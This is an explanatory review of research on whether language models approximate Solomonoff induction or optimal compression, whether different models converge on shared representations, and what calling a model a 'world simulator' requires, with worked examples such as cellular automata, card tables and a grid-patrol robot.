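The first part is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Output from the seeded generator has almost no epiplexity, because no feasible model predicts it better than even odds would, and a program that assigns even odds is very short.

To see the difference in trained networks, they used cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row:

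- With rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly.
- With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the loss did not fall at all.
- With rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly as the models got more computation.

Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits can specify any of them, and the starting row determines the final row. The universal predictor would therefore soon predict all three rules perfectly. The language models learned one easily, could not learn another, and benefited from long training on the third.

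A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training curve and its final loss. Under the Chinchilla law, for a trillion tokens and an unlimited model size, this area is B × D^(1−b) × b/(1−b), where D is the number of tokens and B and b are fitted constants. This comes to about 100 billion bits (12.6 gigabytes) with the original fit and 70 billion with the 2024 re-fit. The remaining loss adds up to about 2.7 trillion bits, so what the model learns is around 3% of the total. The estimate is probably too high, since a more rigorous method usually gives an epiplexity several times smaller. In the epiplexity paper's measurements, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable.

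On Rule 54, models that had to predict the final row directly kept learning more as they got more computation, probably by picking up shortcuts such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. Models that could work through the intermediate rows did worse at first. Past a certain amount of computation they suddenly did better, and their estimated description became much shorter, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself 48 times. A predictor with limited computation may therefore need a longer program than the one that produced the data, and it can have a fairly low loss without having found the short one.

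### The case for language models as approximations

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the compression argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Suppose you want to do well on a dataset Y and also have a large amount of unlabelled data X. A good compressor given both will use patterns from X to save bits on Y. The ideal saving is K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y), the amount of structure they share, and a compressor that found the shortest program would capture almost all of it. Because a neural network is a kind of program and training searches for good settings of it, Sutskever treated training a large network as a practical approximation to that ideal compressor.

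This explains why predicting ordinary text might help with tasks that nobody trained the model to do. But it doesn't show how good the approximation is. Gradient descent adjusts one network a little at a time and could miss a short program completely, as it did with rule 30.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Google DeepMind researchers that stated the idea as a theorem and tested it in an experiment. The weighted mixture that minimises the loss on many sources also updates its weights as it reads each new sequence. A network can reach that optimum only if it is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds it.

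For some simple families of sources, researchers can compute the exact mixture and compare trained networks with it. The networks matched it almost perfectly on coin flips, on coins whose bias changes at unknown times, and on sequences in which each symbol depends on a variable number of earlier ones.

In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues extended this to the universal predictor. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length and running time, and trained networks on the outputs. They proved that the mixture behind this data approaches Solomonoff's M as the limits grow. They also proved that the programs don't have to come from coin flips. This helps because most random programs print something trivial. A simple statistical model for choosing programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones. Networks trained on this data did better on other algorithmic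 tasks, such as reversing a string.

The theorem is about the data, and the experiments used small networks. Neither shows how close a network comes to M, which nobody can compute. Networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols matched the exact mixture at that length, but at 1,024 symbols the Transformers failed badly, while the exact mixture still worked.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless see the theorem as arguably the strongest justification for training on huge, varied collections of text, which they regard as biased but approximately universal sets of sources. They accept that such a collection doesn't cover everything a program could produce and that some gap will always remain. They also cite a test in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that any exact mixture must satisfy.

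They measure the gap by splitting a model's loss into three parts: the source's entropy, the universal predictor's excess loss over that entropy, and the model's excess loss over the universal predictor. They write the last part as a KL divergence, which can't be negative, but the model's excess loss can be negative when averaged over real text. A model trained on trillions of tokens will easily outperform a universal predictor that has been given no text, so a fair comparison would have to give both the same training text.

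*Proof idea*, a sketch of a proof, starts instead from the network's weights. It argues that a transformer run repeatedly on its own output works like a universal machine with limited time and memory. If so, Bayesian learning over its weights would be a bounded form of Solomonoff's method. The sketch describes an idealised learner, because Bayesian learning keeps every setting of the weights that fits the data, in proportion to its probability, whereas real training ends with one setting.

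### What Wan and Mei prove

Wan and Mei make the strongest claim, that ordinary training on ordinary text approximates Solomonoff's prior. Their proof builds programs for each text x from three parts: the arithmetic code for x under the language model, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for continuing the text. Adding up 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives M̄(x). The sum M(x) includes all of these programs, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). A lower loss makes the arithmetic code shorter, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

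All of that is correct, but it is too weak to establish the conclusion, because M̄ can rise and still remain far below M. The construction would also work with the generative model that Delétang and colleagues built from gzip, and a better version of gzip would raise its M̄ too, so the theorem doesn't distinguish a language model from any other compressor.

The sum also omits the model's weights. Wan and Mei build the trained model into the universal machine, so no program has to include it. This is legitimate because the choice of machine changes program lengths only by a constant. But here the constant is the size of the model, which is over a trillion bits for 70 billion parameters.

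The second theorem says that the model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff's. It replaces M with M̄ in both halves of the fraction that gives the prediction, and that only works if M̄ is close to M or falls short of it by the same factor for every continuation. Here is a made-up case where it doesn't:

| Next symbol | M̄ | M | Prediction from M̄ | Prediction from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
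| 0 | 0.009 | 0.3 | 90% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 10% | 70% |

M̄ is below M in both rows, as the first theorem requires, yet their predictions are nearly opposite. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M. The second theorem holds under that assumption, but it leaves open most of what we wanted to know, which is whether M̄ is in fact close to M.

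### The objection from the training objective

The main theoretical objection from Zenil and colleagues, first published in January 2026, is that minimising the loss only means matching the probabilities in the training data. The loss doesn't involve listing programs or giving short ones more weight, so a low loss doesn't imply that a model predicts as Solomonoff's method would. More computation brings the model closer to matching those probabilities but doesn't change the target.

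Grau-Moya's experiment answers this objection for one kind of data. If random programs generate the training text, matching the text's probabilities amounts to weighting programs by length. Zenil and colleagues accept the example but attribute the result to the process that generated the data. They also accept that a network might learn something like Solomonoff's method internally, so the two sides disagree less than a reader would expect from their papers' titles. The objection still applies to models trained on internet text, because no theorem shows that the sources of that text are weighted in anything like the universal way. Whether a model learns such a weighting has to be tested by experiment.

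### Asking models to write the short program

In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models 128-byte sequences from audio, DNA and Wikipedia text, and asked for the shortest Python program that prints each one. They also made artificial sequences by combining simple operations such as counting, repeating and reversing.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B wrote programs that failed to reproduce 78% of the natural sequences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on about 40%. On the artificial sequences, which follow clear patterns, Llama failed on 67% and GPT-4o on 55%. A program that listed the 128 numbers would have counted as correct, so in many of these cases the model failed to copy the sequence. When GPT-4o's programs for Wikipedia text worked, they were on average nearly twice as long as the gzip version of the text.

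Yoran and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million artificial examples. It solved 92.5% of new artificial examples, with programs a little over half the size of gzip's output, but it solved almost none of the natural sequences.

These results are weak evidence for comparing language models with the universal predictor. A model can give good probabilities for a text without being able to write a program that prints it. Also, 128 bytes of Wikipedia probably have no program much shorter than the text itself, so even the shortest program would score little better than one that contains an exact copy of the text. The models date from 2024, so their failure rates are out of date. The test does show that a model's ability to predict patterns in a sequence has to be measured separately from its ability to write them as a program.

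### Testing the guarantee directly

Zenil and colleagues report a more relevant test from a companion paper, *Solomonoff-like properties in served language models* (2026). If a mixture gives a predictor a weight of w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits on any sequence, however long. The K(μ) bound follows from the same argument.

One experiment compared 26 open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The KT code predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gave the KT code a weight of 0.10 would never use over 3.32 bits more than the KT code. After 24 digits, every model exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The best model used 4.5 bits more than the KT code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Treating the three digits as equally likely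 uses 38 bits in total for 24 digits.

However, 3.32 bits is the wrong standard for Solomonoff's predictor. The researchers chose the weight of 0.10, whereas the universal predictor would give the KT code a weight that depends on the length of the code's program. If that program takes 200 bits, the predictor could be up to 200 bits behind the KT code and still satisfy its guarantee. None of the 26 models was further behind than that.

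A second test has the same weakness. The researchers tested whether a model's predictions could be a mixture of 177,591 simple programs they had listed. They ruled this out in 80 of 91 runs, because the model gave some probability to continuations that none of those programs would print. The universal predictor would fail too, since its mixture includes every other program as well.

The longer runs are harder to explain by the choice of weights, because a mixture's deficit must eventually stop growing whatever its weights are. In runs of up to 256 digits, the deficits of the three models closest to the bound leveled off at between 7 and 13 bits. The deficits of three others kept growing, roughly as the sequence length raised to a power between 0.26 and 0.59. We would expect this from a predictor whose deficit isn't guaranteed to stop growing, although 256 digits is too short to be sure that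 the growth would continue.

The test format could explain some of this. The researchers counted only the probability that a model gave to the three digits and rescaled it to add up to one, which for one model discarded 83% of its probability. In another of their measurements, putting a space after each digit made an apparent trend with model size mostly disappear. Running the six models on several thousand digits in a few different formats would show whether the growing deficits are real.

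Another of their experiments raises doubts about the universal predictor as an ideal. They took 48 hidden programs, showed several predictors the first 16 bits of each program's output, and scored their guesses for the next 64 bits. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right, barely better than chance, but this is weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens. A predictor that weighted the programs matching those bits by length, as Solomonoff's method does, got 65%, while one that weighted them equally got 75%. In this test, having the right programs among the candidates helped more than favoring short ones.

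## Judging claims that networks learn an optimal or shared representation

The compressors covered so far are lossless, so the receiver gets back every byte. JPEG is lossy. *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (Conklin, 2026) gives the example of a photo that takes 25 megabytes as raw pixels and 3 as a JPEG, which drops fine variations in colour that people hardly notice. Lossy compression needs a purpose to determine what can be thrown away.

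Conklin and colleagues argue that training a language model is lossy compression for the purpose of prediction. One of their figures is headed "LLMs Learn an Optimal Compression of the Internet". Their evidence comes from the network's internal representations, which are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer produces for every token the network reads.

### The information bottleneck

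The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, defines the best lossy compression for predicting something. X is the input, Y is what the network has to predict, and Z is its representation of X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average number of bits that knowing X saves in describing Z, or the reverse. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

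where β sets how much a bit of information about Y is worth. With β near zero, every input gets the same representation. With a very large β, Z keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y.

Suppose each input is a card that is red or black and large or small, with all four kinds equally likely. Y is one of two symbols and depends only on the card's colour.

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) if the colour always determines Y | I(Y;Z) if the colour predicts Y 90% of the time |
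|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |

Keeping only the colour preserves all the available information about Y in the fewest bits, whether or not Y is noisy. But when Y is noisy, Z has to hold nearly twice as many bits about the card as it does about Y.

Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. They divide expressivity by complexity, call the result optimality, and treat a score of 1 as the bound. In the noisy case, the best representation that carries 0.53 bits about Y scores only 0.53. The researchers acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter than their bound, but their attempts to compute that limit failed for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens.

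### Measuring information in a network's vectors

Their method, the soft-entropy estimator, works as follows:

1. Run the model over 10,000 passages from C4, each up to 512 tokens long, and record the vector for every token at every layer.
2. Ignore each vector's length and compare its direction with 100 random directions. Divide a weight of 1 among the 100, with the largest shares going to the closest.
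3. Average these shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result. It is high if the vectors point in many directions and low if they point in similar ones.
4. Compute the same entropy using only the vectors for one input token, such as "cat". Do this for every token, average the results by how common the tokens are, and subtract that average from the entropy in step 3. This gives I(X;Z).

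To compute I(Y;Z), the method groups the vectors by the next token. It then averages the results over layers and divides them by log₂ 100 (6.6 bits), the highest entropy that 100 directions allow. It needs only one pass through the model, so it works on models with 32 billion parameters, for which older methods need far too much memory.

Ideally, X would be all the earlier text and Y all the later text. But most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore use labels of one to four tokens, with the same length for X and Y.

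### Two phases of training

Public checkpoints from throughout OLMo2 7B's training show two phases. In the first, the model's vectors gained information about the next token. In the second, which took up most of training, they lost information about the input token but kept what they had about the next one, so the score rose towards 1 as the loss levelled off. With labels of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell in the second phase. The two phases also appeared with text from two other datasets and with 50 directions instead of 100.

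The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, then oscillated and slowly drifted away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training. Their results for other models suggest that the amount of training data matters too:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
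|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | still gaining information |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 214 | compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | drifts away from the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | fails to approach the bound |

Pythia 1.4B is only slightly larger than OLMo2 1B, but it was trained on less than a tenth as much text and compressed better. A small model may fail to compress well because it has too much to learn for its size, rather than because it is below a fixed threshold.

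Conklin and colleagues also measured 75 finished open-weight models, and all were near the bound. Across 47 models, the optimality score correlated at 0.52 with average results on six benchmarks. It therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranking, a much weaker link than the one between bits per character and scores in the 2024 comparison. Information about which of two answers people prefer predicted the benchmark results better, with a correlation of 0.76.

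### Whether the compression is optimal

Conklin and colleagues measured how much information the model's vectors hold about the passage it is reading. The phrase "Compression of the Internet" suggests something different, that the model's weights hold a compressed copy of its training data.

The bound also assumes that everything Z holds about Y comes from X. That isn't true when X is only the last few tokens, because the vectors also depend on earlier ones. For example, if a network represents only the next letter from the machine that prints ABACABAD over and over, its Z holds 1.75 bits about that letter but only 1 bit about the current one. If X is only the current letter, the network would score 1.75, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. If X covered the last four letters, I(X;Z) would also be 1.75 bits and the score would be 1.

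Some of the four-token estimates for real models appear to cross the bound. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise, which may be right, but a real crossing is also possible with labels this short. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that a model has discarded everything irrelevant.

Longer labels create another problem because they repeat less often. If every label occurred only once, each input label and its output label would identify the same single vector. I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) would then be equal, and even an untrained network would score exactly 1. The sample contains at most about five million tokens, so many three- and four-token labels must be rare. This may partly explain why models score closer to 1 with longer labels. It can't explain the two phases, because the labels stay the same throughout training. Conklin and colleagues consider estimates for labels of up to three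 tokens reliable because they settle after about 5,000 passages.

A higher score doesn't mean that a model is closer to the entropy of text, either. Suppose the earlier text could save 6 bits on the next token. One network keeps 1 bit about that text, which is useful, and another keeps 10 bits, of which 6 are useful. The first scores 1 and the second 0.6. But if both make full use of what they keep, the second network's loss equals the entropy, while the first's is 5 bits above it.

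### The earlier dispute over compression phases

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same two phases in a small network trained to classify 4,096 patterns. They suggested that the compression phase explains why deep networks work well on new data. To measure the information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different activation function, the formula that determines a neuron's output. The original network used tanh, which squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1. Theirs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers showed no compression phase, but the network could still generalise.

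The bins explain the difference. As a tanh network's weights grow during training, more of its neurons' outputs end up near −1 or 1, in the two outermost bins. The measured information in a neuron with mostly such outputs then falls to about one bit. But the network itself doesn't bin its outputs, so 0.991 and 0.998 remain different values even though the measurement puts them in the same bin.

For a fixed set of 4,096 equally likely patterns, the true mutual information in a tanh network stays at 12 bits throughout training, because each pattern almost certainly produces a different output. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned estimate instead measures clustering, or how closely the network groups inputs of the same class. The paper also found evidence that compression may not be what makes a network generalise.

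Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the binning problem by training networks whose neurons could take only a limited number of values, which let them compute the information exactly. The output layer always compressed. In tanh networks, the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and in ReLU networks none did. So the original finding of compression wasn't just an artefact of the bins, but it doesn't hold for networks in general.

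The same issue arises with language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer almost certainly gives every prompt a different final vector, both before and after training. Strictly speaking, then, a language model's vectors retain all the information in the prompt. They made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at one layer.

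The fall in complexity in OLMo2 7B must therefore mean that vectors for different tokens come to point in more similar directions. The highest token-level complexity among the open-weight models is 0.15, or about 1 bit, while identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits, so the soft-entropy estimator misses most of the information in the vectors. Its results could still matter, because later layers may be unable to use very small differences between vectors.

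A different kind of measurement gives some support for a late compression phase. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how many directions the vectors spread across in OLMo and Pythia models. It found three phases. In one of them, the vectors concentrated along their main directions while performance on other tasks improved significantly.

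### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Conklin and colleagues found that the open-weight models they compared ended up near the same point on the bound, and they take this as a sign that the models have a similar information structure. But the two numbers that give a model's position on the bound can't establish this, because two networks could each keep one useful bit without keeping the same one. To find out whether models share a representation, researchers have to compare how the models represent the same items.

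*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares the representations learned by models trained only on text with those learned by models trained only on images. It hypothesizes that capable models of all kinds are converging on one representation, a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Text and images correspond to the shadows.

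They used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures most similar to the picture according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to the caption according to the language model. If two of those ten pictures belong with two of those ten captions, the overlap is 0.2. The alignment score is the average overlap across all pairs.

Language models that compressed text to fewer bits per byte also grouped captions more like vision models group pictures, and the relationship between compression and this alignment was linear. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that performed well on many tasks were also more alike.

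The highest alignment between a language model and a vision model was 0.16. This is far above the roughly 0.01 that unrelated models would score with 1,024 pairs, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. It also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of separate events. Some learners place two observations close together when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, then any two pictures occur together exactly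 as often as their descriptions do. These learners would therefore end up with the same similarities whether they learned from pictures or from descriptions.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that text and images carry the same information. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and a picture can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and expect missing information to restrict how closely the representations of language and vision models align. Alignment rose when they used more detailed captions, as we would expect if they are right.

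### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes:

- **Width.** Some measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items. When the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items, these measures give high scores even to random, unrelated vectors.
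- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeats the search for the best layers and recalculates the score. After many shuffles, the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. For example, if the original score is 0.6 and this threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

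Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of language and vision models. For linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that uses all pairs of items, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which items are near each other.

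The correction rules out chance overlap but not shallow similarity. If a language model and a vision model both separate birds from maps, their nearest neighbours will overlap far more than shuffled ones, even if they agree on little else. A more demanding test would check whether two models agree on the nearest neighbours within a set of similar birds.

Later work in 2026 disputes what the correction shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast doesn't establish that convergence is only local. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflicting conclusions to criteria of different strength. For instance, sharing neighbours is easier than sharing distances. A claim that models "converge" is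 therefore incomplete unless it specifies the criterion.

Researchers had also questioned whether the trend continues for newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it does, as long as the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained text and image models can even align better than models trained explicitly to match text with images. But they still align much less closely than two models trained on the same kind of data, so the kind of data still strongly affects what a model learns.

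### Shared structure and reality

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to. Huh and colleagues propose that models converge to a representation of the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probabilities are not a representation, so a model's vectors can't converge to them. A model could represent the probabilities, but Huh and colleagues would then need to explain what representing them involves.

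A bigger problem is that agreement between models doesn't show that they represent the world accurately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the alignment measures capture only similar structure, which could come from spurious correlations, and calls for tests based on how models use their representations. People's habits also shape both captions and photographs. If people photograph and write about dogs mostly as pets, text and image models could learn similar representations of dogs that leave out most of how dogs live.

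The most important gap for the simulator claim is that these experiments mostly use still pictures and their captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied whether models converge in how they represent the effects of actions. Two models could both represent a photo of a full glass as similar to one of an empty glass, but predict different outcomes when someone tips the full glass over.

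## Deciding what "world simulator" requires

A flight simulator tracks an aircraft's speed, height and heading, and updates them whenever the pilot moves the controls. Some people who call a language model a world simulator mean that it similarly tracks the state of a world and updates it as things happen. Others mean only that it can keep producing plausible text.

### From "Simulators" to Sora

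*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people think by trying out events on a small model of reality in their heads. Reinforcement learning later gave the term a technical meaning, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and the agent sees only part of the result.

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer Janus applied the idea of simulation to language models in the essay "Simulators". AI safety theorists had mostly discussed agents, which pursue goals, genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. Janus argued that GPT models are none of these, as the Astral Codex Ten post *Janus Simulators* recounts. If you sample a token from a base model's probabilities, add it to the text and repeat, the text grows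 according to a learned rule. Janus compared this rule to the laws of physics, and the people who appear in the text to things that obey those laws, whether a student who passes an exam or one who fails it.

On a weak reading of the essay, the model simulates text, since it supplies the rule for extending a text. On a strong reading, it simulates the process that writes the text, such as a person deciding what to say next. A perfect predictor would match that process's probabilities, but this alone doesn't show that it goes through the same steps.

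*From Tokens to States* (2026) formalizes the weak reading. A world model needs states, actions and a rule for moving from one state to the next. For a language model, the state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the rule adds that token to the end. Every language model fits this description, and so does a text generator built from gzip. Fitting it is therefore not evidence that a system models the world outside the text.

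OpenAI made the phrase "world simulator" famous in February 2024 with *Video generation models as world simulators*, which presented Sora. Sora could generate up to a minute of video from a written prompt. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn visual noise into clean video. In OpenAI's examples, people and objects moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turned, and often persisted while hidden from view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks.

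In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that Sora didn't model shattering glass accurately and that eating didn't always change the food correctly, so the burger was one success among mixed results. OpenAI evaluated the videos by looking at them and gave no success rates. The report's text was also more cautious than its title, describing larger video models as "a promising path" towards simulators.

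In a comment quoted by the headset maker VIVE, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that a video generator needs only one plausible sample to succeed. Suppose a vase breaks in 30% of falls from a shelf. A generator that always shows it breaking makes a realistic video every time but greatly overstates the chance that it breaks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasted Sora, which predicts images, with a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores a list of objects and computes where each one goes next. In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, he pointed to videos in which people and animals vanish or appear from nowhere.

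### Testing video models on physical laws

Sora's examples couldn't show whether a video model learns physical laws or imitates similar scenes. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own models on simple two-dimensional videos whose physics they controlled. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling under gravity. The models saw the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generated the rest.

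For the ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos with sizes and speeds within the training range. This was nearly perfect, since measuring velocities from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. With sizes or speeds outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data and larger models didn't reliably reduce it. As a smaller model's training set grew from 30,000 videos to three million, its error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

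The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and held back ten for testing. The share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from six combinations to 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the improvement could come from more variety, more data or both.

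When the models made mistakes, they seemed to imitate the nearest training example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn around, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest example. A model trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball.

These models were small and had seen only coloured shapes. Far fewer speeds would fall outside the range of a model trained on a large part of the world's video, so we can't infer from this experiment how often such a model would fail. The experiment does show that a model can predict familiar cases nearly perfectly without having learned the law behind them. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, draws a similar conclusion about current video models. Objects in their videos generally fall and liquids flow, but nothing forces the videos to obey physical laws.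 It remains an open question whether a model can learn how the world works by watching video, without acting in the world.

### Simulators that respond to actions

Sora's users wrote a prompt and watched the resulting video, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene frame by frame in response to users' actions. Users can therefore see what happens if they turn left or open a door. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Genie 3's developers acknowledging that this is harder than generating a whole video at once, because errors build up. Scenes stayed largely consistent for several minutes, and the model's visual memory went back about one minute. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 supported only a few minutes of interaction and could not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

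World Labs doesn't count Genie 3 as a simulator. In its terms, a renderer outputs images, a planner outputs actions, and a simulator must output the state itself, such as shapes, positions and physical properties that another program can compute with. World Labs sells a product that does some of this, but it classes one of its own models as a renderer.

This standard is sensible for an engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will stand, but less useful for finding out what a network has learned, because a network that outputs only pixels or words may still track positions internally. A fair test should also describe the situation in the prompt without giving the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt mentions a falling apple, we can't tell whether the apple falls because the model captures the physics or because the prompt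 asked for it.

### Four claims

The table separates four things that people may mean when they call a language model a world simulator, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampling:** the model produces plausible text. | Readers and statistical tests can't tell its text from human text of the same kind. | They can tell reliably. |
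| **States:** it represents states of the world behind the text. | A simple probe reads the state from the model's activations but not from the raw text, and altering that representation alters the output to match. | Altering what the probe reads leaves the output unchanged, and no other representation of the state turns up. |
| **Change:** it represents how those states change, including under interventions. | After an unusual action, the represented state becomes what the world's rules dictate. | The represented state follows the usual course of events instead. |
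| **Rollouts:** someone can run it forward accurately for long stretches. | Over hundreds of steps, its outcomes occur as often as they do in the real domain. | Its outcomes drift away from the real ones. |

Each claim also needs a domain. A model could support all four for chess and only the first for cookery.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful criteria for the states claim. The criteria start from a simplified description of the world, such as the position of every piece on a board. A network contains a model of the world at that level of detail if a simple function of its activations gives the same description you would get by looking at the world directly. The paper's example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron indicated whether the reviewer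 was pleased.

The probe must be simple, because a complicated enough one could work out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function could read the description from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world, so finding a map inside a language model may show only that the model kept what was in its data. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the network might store the state in a form the probe can't read.

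Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of interventions, which are changes that someone makes from outside. Interventions can break patterns that hold when nobody interferes. In text, for example, a falling barometer often comes before rain. A model that has learned only this pattern will also predict rain when someone pushes the needle down.

Good rollouts need more than a good rule for single steps. If an error in a ball's position doubles at every bounce, an error of one millimetre grows to about a metre after ten bounces. No simulator can then follow a particular ball for long, so the criterion in the table is the frequency of outcomes rather than an exact match.

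### The condition for representing change

The change claim has a precise form:

f(next state) = T(f(state), action).

Here f translates a state of the world into the model's internal code, and T is the model's rule for updating that code. The equation has to hold for every state and every action in the domain. It means that letting the world change and then encoding the new state gives the same result as encoding the old state and then letting the model update the code.

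The code can leave out details, such as a robot's colour when only its position matters. But a model that gave everything the same code would satisfy the equation trivially. *AI in a vat* (2025), which studies how far a world model can be simplified, therefore combines a condition of this kind with the requirement that the simplified model produce the same observations with the same probabilities.

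Suppose a robot moves around a grid of nine squares, and a log records each move and the square it leads to. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it is.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

In every training log, the robot starts at A and patrols the outer edge clockwise. One model stores the robot's row and column, and updates them according to the move. Another stores a number from 1 to 8 for the stage of the patrol, and adds one after every move, going back to 1 after 8. Both predict every square in every patrol with certainty, so their losses on the squares are zero. They differ once someone takes over the controls:

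| Robot's square | Move | True next square | Row-and-column model | Patrol counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | down | F | F | F |
| B | left | A | A | C |
| B | down | E | E | C |
| A | up, into the wall | A | A | B |

The row-and-column model meets the condition for all nine squares and four moves, while the counter meets it only for the moves in the patrol. A probe could read the robot's square from the counter throughout a patrol, so the counter represents a state of the world, but it doesn't represent what the moves do.

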